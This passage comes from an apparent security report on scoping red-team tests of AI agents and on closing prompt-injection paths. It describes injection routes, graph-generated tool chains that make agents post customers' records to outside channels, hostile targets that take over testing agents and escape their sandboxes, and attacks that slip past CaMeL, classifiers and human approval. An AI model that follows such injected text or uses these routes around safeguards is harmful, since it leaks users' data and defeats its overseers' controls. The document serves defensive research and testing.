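The prediction is too low for three of the models and far too high for Sonnet 5. A team that ranked the models by the attacker's first attempt would have rated GPT-5.5 safer than Sonnet 5, although GPT-5.5 failed on more than twice as many tasks when the attacker kept trying. Sonnet 5's failure rate also depended on the attacker's goal. It was 40.57% when the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer and 7.90% when the attacker wanted the agent to change something in an application.

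One direct test did find attempts to be nearly independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a very small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which obeyed at least one of ten attempts 99.6% of the time. Resending the same prompt lowered this to 93.6%. Because this model is so easy to fool, the result is weak evidence of how repeated attempts work against a strong one.

Attackers also differ in how many attempts they need. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public competition in attacking an email assistant, the teams that beat a classifier needed 89 submissions on average before their first success, with a spread of ±426. If every team had had the same fixed chance of success per submission, the standard deviation would also have been about 89. Some teams evidently succeeded quickly, while others took hundreds or thousands of tries. The average excludes teams that never succeeded.

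The 87% is therefore a rough guide at best. It's better to measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, using an attacker that revises its text. The number of attempts should also suit the entry point. A stranger can send the office assistant hundreds of emails, but may have only one chance to tamper with a supplier's page before somebody notices.

### What CVSS and AIVSS can rank

Security teams usually rank ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS measures severity and is "not a measure of risk." The database scores only a flaw's innate characteristics and leaves each organisation to work out what the flaw would mean for its own systems. If a vendor withholds the details, the flaw gets a worst-case score, which can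 be 10.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts CVSS for agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to 19 March. An assessor gives each of ten features of the agent a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They include its autonomy, the reach of its tools, its memory, how unpredictable it is, and whether it can change its own configuration. If F is the sum of the ten,

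uplift = (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 otherwise. M is 1 with weak defences, 0.83 with partial ones, and 0.67 with strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. With F at 6.5 and T at 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, so the AIVSS score is 7.1 and the rating moves from Low to High. Adding an uplift is sensible, since the same flaw can do more damage in an agent that acts on its own. OWASP also makes the useful point that when the uplift is large, the company should restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw.

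AIVSS is less helpful for choosing what to test. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores in all four bands, from Low to Critical, but their AIVSS scores put seven in Critical and three in High. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equal, so AIVSS doesn't help a red team choose which of the seven Critical examples to test first.

In OWASP's own examples, the uplift breaks one tie and swaps only one pair of flaws, both rated Critical, although OWASP expects it to change the order considerably. The formula makes large changes unlikely, because if two flaws have the same F, T and M, the one with the higher CVSS score always gets the higher AIVSS score. Flaws in a single agent will often share most of these values, so the ranking will mostly follow CVSS.

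M also can't fall below 0.67. If the company cuts off the sandbox's network, path C's score drops to zero, but an AIVSS score of 9.9 drops only to 6.6. An assessor would presumably delete the finding, but the formula can't represent a closed path. OWASP calls the 0.67 floor provisional and wants data from real deployments to adjust it.

AIVSS scores are also ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore warns against averaging them, and multiplying one by a probability is unsound for the same reason. A team that wants a path score should estimate the harm in money or lost records. The team can still use the ten features as a checklist and the bands to explain its findings to managers.

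### Rare severe paths or shared steps

The three invented paths overlap. Adding up the scores of the paths that use each step gives another ranking:

| Step | Paths | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | A and C | 0.72 |
| Sandbox with the password | C | 0.54 |
| Company files | A and B | 0.275 |

The inbox accounts for 0.72 of the 0.815 total. A team has good reason to start with shared steps like this, because it can learn about several paths from one test. MITRE's work on OpenClaw used past attacks to find such chokepoints, but a team can use path scores to look for them before any attack has happened.

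But a score based on expected harm treats one loss of $1 million as equal to a thousand losses of $1,000, even though a company might survive the small losses and not the large one. The scores of rare paths are also the least reliable, as the guess of 0.001 for path C showed, so one bad estimate can put a severe path near the bottom of the list.

It seems best to start with the steps that several attack paths share, but to reserve a fixed part of the budget for paths that lead to harm the company couldn't undo, wherever those paths rank. These two priorities conflict less if testers can examine a step without running a whole attack, because one test of the inbox then covers both path A and path C.

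### Testing a step with probes

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a document and asks the agent a question, but the agent doesn't follow the instruction. The tester can't tell from this result whether the search missed the document, a ranking step discarded it, or the model read it and ignored the instruction.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues present a way around this in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, a November 2025 paper from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. They treat the agent as a graph and insert the hostile text directly on an arrow, for example between the search tool and the model. They call the entry point an injection probe. Evaluation probes further along check whether the attack has affected each later step.

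They tried the method on NVIDIA's AI-Q research assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches, and writes a report. The steps always run in the same order. The researchers wrote 22 scenarios, each with an attacker's goal and a test for success. The attack came from the user in eight scenarios and from the search results in the other 14. They ran 21 attacks per scenario five times each, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored each run from 0 to 1 at three points, which gave 6,930 scores.

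| Source of the attack | Score after first summary | Score in final report |
|---|---|---|
| User (direct) | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Search results (indirect) | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Direct attacks became slightly more effective along the chain, while indirect ones lost more than half their effect. One likely reason is that each rewrite drops material that has little to do with the question, while the user's request stays in force throughout. The paper says the two later steps reduced the indirect risk by 68% and 65%, but its scores fit only if those percentages are the share of risk that remained after each step, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17.

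At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios, which the averages don't show. For a few scenarios in which the assistant had readily added an attacker's links or text to its report, the researchers then told the model that writes the report to leave out unrelated links and text. The average score fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded in each of those scenarios. The researchers didn't check whether the new instruction made ordinary reports worse.

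#### What the probe scores assume

An injection probe tests the agent as though it had already retrieved the hostile text. This makes the test fast and easy to interpret, but its score covers only what happens after retrieval. To rank a complete path, a team has to multiply that score by the chance of retrieval. If one in 20 relevant searches brought up the poisoned document, the final score of 0.17 would become 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.0085. This is still not quite a probability, because the researchers gave half a point for partial success.

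The chance of retrieval may be much higher than one in 20. The EchoLeak researchers found a way to raise it, and an assistant that summarises every new message will read almost anything a stranger sends.

The fall from 0.38 to 0.17 is also less reassuring for the office assistant than for the research assistant. The research assistant's tools can only read, so the harm appears in the final report, after two rounds of rewriting. The office assistant could read a hostile page and send an email in its next step, so the first score is probably the better guide for agents like it.

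A language model scored many of the results. When people checked 99 final reports, its scores matched theirs exactly in 76.8% and were within half a point in 98%. Its average score was slightly lower than theirs, 0.27 against 0.30, so the results may slightly understate the danger. The study covers one configuration of one assistant, and Ghosh and colleagues present the figures as early and directional.

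For the office assistant, a tester could insert an instruction to search the files for salaries into the result of an inbox search. If one of the next few calls runs that file search, the model has followed the instruction. The tester could then check the mail tool separately by calling it with a stranger's address and seeing whether anything stops the message.

### Letting a graph propose the tests

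Probes help a team test the steps it has thought of, while X-AgentRed searches for harmful sequences that nobody has listed. It is similar to STAC, which builds chains of harmless-looking calls, but it takes its chains from a graph instead of asking a model to invent them. Jung and colleagues argue that a model inventing the chains will tend to produce familiar combinations of tools.

X-AgentRed's model lists each tool's preconditions, its effects, and the harms those effects could lead to. A tool that shares a document needs an existing document, a recipient, and permission to change who can see the document. Its effect is to give the recipient access, and the possible harm is a leak. An arrow runs from one tool to another if an effect of the first can satisfy a precondition of the second. There is an arrow from creating a document to sharing one, but none from reading to sharing, because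 reading a document doesn't give anyone permission to share it.

The finished graph has 29,367 arrows, about 3.5% of the 835,396 possible pairs. Each tool therefore leads to about 32 others on average, which gives roughly 914 × 32⁴, or a billion, sequences of five. That is far fewer than 6 × 10¹⁴ but still too many to run, so the software samples them:

1. It picks a harm, such as a leak of sensitive information, and a tool that could cause it.
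2. It walks backwards from that tool along randomly chosen arrows until the path reaches a set length.
3. A model turns the path into a scenario, with an innocent user request and a starting situation in which the path could cause the harm.
4. The target agent works on the request. The software adapts the user's follow-up messages until harm occurs or the turns run out.
5. If harm occurs, the software swaps some of the less important tools for their neighbours in the graph and tries again. If a missing precondition blocked the agent, the software adds the precondition to the graph and rebuilds the earlier steps to meet it.

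Tracing each path backwards from a tool that could do damage saves the red team from spending much of its time on sequences that lead nowhere dangerous, as it would if it traced paths forwards.

In one resulting scenario, an agent has to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a closing summary to the billing team. The path has 12 steps across payment, order, ticket and messaging tools. The agent posts the customer's contact details, purchases and payment records to the billing team's Slack channel, which includes an outside debt-collection company. In another scenario, a request for a report on company funds fails at first because a database query lacks an authenticated source. After the software adds the missing steps, the agent posts the company's holdings to a channel with 214 members.

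#### How much it finds

Jung and colleagues gave each method 250 scenarios per target model. Two judging models had to agree that harm had occurred, that its cause was plausible, and that every user request was innocent.

| Target model | X-AgentRed | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 14.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 12.4% |
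| Average | 19.2% | 10.5% |

X-AgentRed did better on every model, though for Claude Opus 4.8 the counts were close, at 19 scenarios against 15. That difference could easily be chance, since each method was run only once. STAC's rates are much lower than in its own paper because the agents here had to carry out the whole chain, instead of starting from a history in which most of it had already happened.

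The graph seems to contribute more than the learning. Random paths from the graph caused harm in 18.0% of scenarios, compared with 27.7% for variations on successful paths. Repaired paths caused harm in 15.5%, even though they had failed before. But the overall rate didn't climb steadily as the software learned. Averaged over the four models, it was 16.5% in the first batch of 50 scenarios, 24% in the second and 20.5% in the fifth.

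Most of the harm behind these percentages appeared after follow-up messages that the software had adapted to get past the agent's earlier responses. Both judges found evidence of harm in the agent's response to the first request in only 1.1% of scenarios, so the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary request goes wrong. The rates also depend heavily on the judges. The average would have been 43% if either judge's opinion had been enough.

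Claude Opus 4.8 simulated the services by writing the tools' responses. It also designed the attacks and was one of the four targets. A real service might refuse a call that the simulator allowed, or allow one that it refused. A team should therefore use test accounts to reproduce a harmful path on the real service before spending money on a repair.

#### Coverage of tools and connections

X-AgentRed used 41.5% of the available tools per target on average, compared with 13.9% for STAC. Higher tool use helps because a test can't reveal problems involving a tool it never runs. But the share of tools used is a weak measure of coverage, since the harm comes from combinations of tools. An average run made 23.2 calls, so 250 runs contain at most about 5,550 pairs of consecutive calls. Even if every pair were different and followed an arrow in the graph, the tests would have covered only 19% of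 the arrows.

For the office assistant, "we tested all six tools" would likewise not be very informative. A useful record lists which of the 27 combinations the team tried, in which order, how many times, and with what kind of attacker. It should also separate the paths the team tested without finding a failure from the paths nobody tested, because a report that lists only failures omits both.

### Setting the scope

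A team can put these methods together as follows:

1. **Start from harms.** List the outcomes the company most wants to avoid, including leaks without an attacker, and trace each one back through the flow graph.
2. **Add the surprises.** Include every connection that appears only in the runtime graph.
3. **Check the software first.** Test permissions, network access and approval steps with direct calls. Set aside paths that these controls block, and note which control each one depends on.
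4. **Score the rest with ranges.** Write "0.01% to 1%" instead of a single guess. If the ranking changes within the range, measure that figure before the others.
5. **Divide the budget.** Spend most of it on high scores and shared steps, some on the worst harms, and a little on paths drawn at random, which can expose wrong labels.
6. **Test steps, then whole paths.** Use probes to find weak steps, then run the most important paths from beginning to end so that retrieval and approval count too.
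7. **Fix the stopping rule in advance.** Decide how many attempts to make and what counts as success before seeing any results.

The stopping rule matters because automated attackers are erratic. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fully broke in 85 times and the worst, qwen2.5-coder:14b, only 25 times. At those rates, a team would need two runs with the best model for at least a 95% chance of a full break-in, but 11 with the worst. These are older models attacking ordinary software flaws, but in agent tests too, a single run without a break-in may be due to chance.

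Running more attempts doesn't remove all doubt. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 public attack attempts. By the 3/*n* rule, that would put the success rate for similar attempts below about 0.05%. As he points out, this result doesn't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker, and he still wouldn't deploy an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

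### When to test again

Test results go out of date when the agent changes. OWASP recommends reassessing an agent after any significant change to its tools, models, memory or outside connections, when new kinds of attack appear, and at regular intervals. Repeating every test each time would take a lot of work, but different changes affect different parts of the path score.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to retest |
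|---|---|---|
| New tool or server | The list of paths, and the model's use of existing tools | Every path through the new tool, and a sample of the old ones |
| New model or version | The chance of obeying, on every path | Probe tests at each entry, then the most important whole paths |
| Wider permissions | The data within reach, the possible exits and the harm | Paths through the tool whose permissions changed |

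When the engineer put a database password in the office assistant's sandbox, the number of combinations rose from 27 to 36, so the team needed to test the nine new ones. A new model adds no combinations but can change P(obey) for all of them. It doesn't affect which servers the sandbox can reach, so the team can keep its earlier results on server access.

The team needs to retest a sample of old paths because a new tool's description can change how the model uses other tools, as the shadowing attack showed. The model can also change without any action by the company, if the provider updates it or sends some requests to a different one. Running a short, fixed set of tests on a regular schedule would catch some of these changes. Ghosh and colleagues recommend keeping scenarios constant so that scores are comparable between versions. But a fixed set gets easier to pass as developers train against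 known attacks, so the team also needs some new tests.

### When the target attacks the tester

A testing agent reads whatever its target returns, so the target can attack it. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents that look for security flaws automatically. It assumed an attacker who controlled only the system under test and knew nothing about the tester. In ten of the 12, the attacker could take over the computer of the person running the test. Three agents had no sandbox. Most of the others had one, but weak separation between their parts and excessive permissions let the attacker escape it.

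The first step worked almost every time, even with strong models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It needed no explicit injected instructions, because the researchers arranged the target so that running the attacker's program looked like progress towards the agent's goal of breaking in. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would find little.

A company that tests its own assistant controls most of the target, but perhaps not the outside MCP servers, web pages and packages that the assistant uses. The testing system is also attractive to attackers, because it may hold login details for many systems and a list of attacks that work. Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing it on the assumption that its model will behave maliciously. For the office assistant, that means running the tests on a disposable machine with invented emails and files, giving the testing system short-lived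 keys that work only on test accounts, and checking from outside the sandbox that it can't reach the company's real systems.

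## What it takes to close a path

A path is closed when the software ensures that no output from the model can complete it. One way to check is to imagine that the attacker chooses every tool call instead of the model. If the attacker still can't get the data, the path is closed. If the data is safe only because the model refuses, a classifier raises an alarm or a person pays attention, the path is still open, though attacks may rarely succeed.

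| Measure | What stops the attack | Does it close the path? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool | The tool isn't there | Yes, for every path through that tool |
| Limiting destinations | Software that checks each destination | Yes, for outsiders who can't see what reaches the permitted destinations |
| Separating the component that reads from the one that acts | Software that restricts what passes between them | Yes, if hostile text could only do harm by choosing the actions |
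| Information-flow rules | Software that checks labels on data | Yes, for the flows that the labels cover |
| Human approval | A person's judgement | No |
| Injection classifiers | Another model's judgement | No |
| Model training | The model's own judgement | No |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, similarly distinguishes enforced controls, such as a policy that blocks unapproved destinations, from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews actions. OpenAI advises companies never to rely on advisory checks alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

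Recent tests support this advice. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who revised an injection six times, seeing only whether it had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, a classifier called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the revised ones succeeded. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless text that the agent needed.

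The user's wording mattered too. Against PIGuard, the revised attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request spelled out the action and its details, but 54.2% of the time when it left the action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". An attacker can add an item to such a list that looks like ordinary data, so a filter that looks for instructions has little to detect.

### Cutting the office assistant's 27 combinations

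The 27 combinations come from three entry points, three private sources and three exits (mail, page fetching and code). Removing the sandbox's network access leaves two exits, which reduces the total to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The user loses little, since an engineer can install the usual software packages in advance. The block has to cover DNS lookups as well as ordinary connections.

Limiting mail to colleagues leaves nine combinations, all of which send data out through page fetching. The mail software should check each recipient against the staff directory, since the model can't be trusted to do it. The assistant can still draft a message to a supplier, but the user has to send it.

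A third cut is harder to choose, because the user needs the web:

| Third cut | Combinations left | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Remove page fetching | 0 | All web research |
| Block page fetching once the assistant has read anything private | 0 | Following links in emails, and checking the web after opening a file |
| Fetch pages only from approved sites | 9, with fewer possible recipients | New suppliers' sites, until someone approves them |

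Blocking page fetching after the first private read looks like the best of the three for most offices. Tallam proposes a similar rule, in which reading confidential data can block outside messages for the rest of the session, but has not tested it on a live agent benchmark. In the running example, the link to the price page is in the supplier's email, so the user would have to copy it into a new session. Doing this twice a week would be a small nuisance, but it would be a serious one at forty times a day.

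An agent that can only visit approved sites can still leak data to those sites. A supplier can read the requests to its own site, so the assistant could leak last year's contract price to a company that would profit from knowing it. Meta suggests letting the agent open only addresses that come from trusted sources, and none that it has written itself. This stops the agent from writing a secret into an address, but it can still reveal one through its choice of which address to open, as the earlier example with sixty links showed.

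The zeros in the table also depend on assumptions that the count leaves out:

- **Colleagues' accounts are safe.** If a criminal has taken over Dana's account, mail to Dana is an exit again. This restores nine combinations if page fetching is only blocked after private reads, or six if the company has removed it, because web pages are then no longer an entry point.
- **Colleagues read their own mail.** Dana's assistant may read the message first, and it may have exits that the user's assistant lacks.
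- **Replies appear as plain text.** If the application displays images, each row of the table gains nine combinations, or six where page fetching is gone.
- **The request contains nothing private.** If the user pastes in a confidential draft, the assistant has private data before it fetches its first page.

The count also covers only theft by outsiders, not the assistant's own mistakes or false information in its replies.

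### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading anything

A designer can keep more of the assistant's tools by preventing untrusted text from determining how the assistant uses them. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send Dana the supplier's latest price, the supplier's text should not be able to change the recipient. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models.

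1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or pages. It writes a short Python program that searches the inbox, extracts the link, fetches the page, extracts the price and emails Dana.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables, which the planning model never sees.
3. When the program has to make sense of some text, such as finding the price on the page, it passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer becomes another variable.
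4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, explains. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

If the price page contains an instruction to search the files and mail the results to a stranger, the agent won't follow it, because the program has no such steps and the quarantined model can't add any. This property, called control-flow integrity, means the agent can take only the steps in a plan made from trusted information.

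The attacker can still change the values that the plan uses. Suppose the inbox search returns a confidential message along with a hostile one. The hostile message could make the quarantined model replace the supplier's link with an address on the attacker's server that contains the confidential text. The program would then fetch that address as planned. CaMeL can block the fetch because the tags show that the address contains text the attacker may not read, but only if someone has written a policy for fetching pages. Such a policy would not catch a false price on the supplier's page.

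An attacker can also influence which branch of a plan the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a screen and calls this attack branch steering. For example, a fake button can lead the agent into a dangerous step that its plan already allowed for.

CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't extend automatically to teams of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. A lead agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction, which the lead agent included in its request without reading it. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model added a step that emailed the details to an outsider.

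The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately between agents. An agent's planning model sees only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence. The design of multi-CaMeL is therefore stronger evidence of its security than the 0.0% result.

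Closing a path makes agents complete fewer tasks. On a set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but on four of five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Some of these losses are unavoidable, since a plan written in advance can't include steps that appear only in an email.

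### FIDES: labelling data as it moves

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes, but limits what it can do after reading untrusted text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and

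readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If the user, the supplier and Dana may read a quote, but only the user and Dana may read last year's contract, then only the user and Dana may read a comparison of the two documents.

FIDES handles the price request as follows:

1. The price page is untrusted, so the software puts its text in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
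2. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or have an isolated model extract the price into another variable. It can also ask a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the page lists a price at all. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little for an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planning model act on it.
3. If the planning model needs the full text, it can open the variable. Everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted.
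4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. It allows an important action only if the decision came from a trusted context, and it can require that everyone who receives outgoing data is entitled to read it.

If the planning model opens the price page and follows the hidden instruction, the email to the attacker fails both checks. A policy that requires passing only one check still allows the summary to go to Dana, because Dana has permission to read it.

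Such a policy protects less against mistakes. If the assistant has read nothing untrusted and attaches the salary file to Dana's email, the software allows it on the assumption that the user meant to share the file. Requiring both checks would stop this leak, but would also block some messages the user wanted to send.

The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, rules out forbidden direct flows of data, but an outsider could still infer information from which tools the agent calls, in what order or when. Costa and colleagues decided against a stricter guarantee because it would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret.

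In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes in the last case, but the researchers examined these by hand and rejected them. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

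| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average completion rate over the four types of task fell from 84% to 50%. Many of the failures were intended. For example, the checks should block a banking task that says to follow the instructions in a file. Other failures happened because GPT-4o got confused about variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

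### Getting some of the lost tasks back

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES because they count an ordinary agent's tasks as if it never had to ask a person for approval. In real use, it has to ask before it does anything important. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without needing approval, while FIDES completed 50.1%.

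Their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1%. It builds on FIDES, but gives the planning model the rules so that it can plan with them in mind. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but one careless endorsement gives the user's authority to any instruction hidden in the email.

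Other successors also recover tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents ELBA, in which the model that reads untrusted text may still use tools, subject to label checks. ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies enforced. When a check blocks an action, *APPA* (2026) has the software search for a permitted way to continue.

Label creep, described earlier, remains a problem. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents without using language models. In the simulations, teams could slow the spread of labels by giving sensitive tools to only a few agents or by using more agents, though using more agents could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. No arrangement stopped the spread entirely, so someone or something has to decide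 when to remove a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a person can decide, which brings back the problem of human approval.

### What people approve

Kolluri and colleagues counted no successful attacks partly because they assumed that a person would notice and stop a harmful call. The evidence on this assumption is discouraging. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe.

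In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replace one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

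Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it published the study when it made the classifier the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so developers might take more care with a real project. But one would expect the drop over a session from anyone who sees the same question fifty times.

People do seem to read some requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and describe work the user cares about. This suggests that agents should ask for approval rarely, and about whole outcomes rather than individual actions.

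OpenAI recommends that an approval request show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. If the office assistant asks only "Allow the mail tool?", the user learns almost nothing about the message. A better request would show that the message contains prices from last year's contract and that the recipient's address came from a supplier's web page. The software should fill in these details from its labels, because a hijacked model could describe the message misleadingly.

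A company can sometimes close the path by replacing approval with a different step. For example, if the user has to type the recipient's address or pick it from a list, an attacker can't use an injection to choose who gets the email.

The classifier is no guarantee either. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so hostile text can't easily reach it. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In a later test by an outside company, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. But the attacks had been tuned to an older Claude model, not to the classifier.

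Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation. His counterexample is a software package with instructions for the agent to run a second package before testing. The second package steals the data, and the command to run it looks like routine setup.

### Where the vendors' advice differs

OpenAI, Google and Meta all recommend limiting an agent's permissions and keeping a person involved in some actions, but they disagree about when to involve that person. Google advises getting the user's approval before the agent changes any of the user's data or takes any action on the user's behalf. Meta requires supervision only if the agent has all three properties in its Rule of Two. OpenAI advises getting approval only for consequential actions, such as sending funds, changing records or contacting customers.

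Google's rule requires approval for the summary to Dana because the assistant is sending mail for the user. Meta's doesn't if Dana is on a list of trusted recipients. Under OpenAI's rule, approval depends on whether the company counts the contract prices as sensitive. Google's rule is the safest in theory, but it would produce the most prompts, and the study of testers suggests that people would soon stop reading them.

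OpenAI also points out that once an assistant has read a confidential file, it can still leak the contents through another permitted route, even if someone approves the final message. The guide therefore tells companies to limit access to data as well as the ways data can leave, and to assess the "blast radius", the harm still possible when all the controls work. Google adds that permissions should adapt to each request, so that an agent filling in a form shares only what the form needs.

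### Removing a capability or accepting the risk

A company can reasonably leave a path open if the likely loss is smaller than the value of the tool. Path B in the previous section, which runs from a supplier's page through the company's files to a requested address, had an invented expected loss of $95 per attempt. Suppose page fetching saves an employee an hour a week, worth about $2,000 a year. The tool is then worth keeping as long as attackers make fewer than about 21 attempts a year.

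The main weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows how often attackers will try. The estimate of how often the model obeys them is also unreliable, but an engineer who removes the tool doesn't need either number.

The database password in the sandbox is an easier case. The expected loss was $540 per attempt, and one success would cost $1 million. Cutting the sandbox's network and moving the password elsewhere might take an engineer a day. That is so little work relative to the harm that there is little point in debating whether the model obeys once in a thousand attempts or once in ten thousand.

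Willison generally prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, because strong models are good at finding ways around barriers when they believe their instructions are legitimate. Anthropic is more willing to rely on its classifier for ordinary work, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Removal can also backfire. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. If the office assistant can't look up a supplier's prices, an employee may paste the contract into a personal chatbot that can look them up, and none of the company's graphs will show that path.
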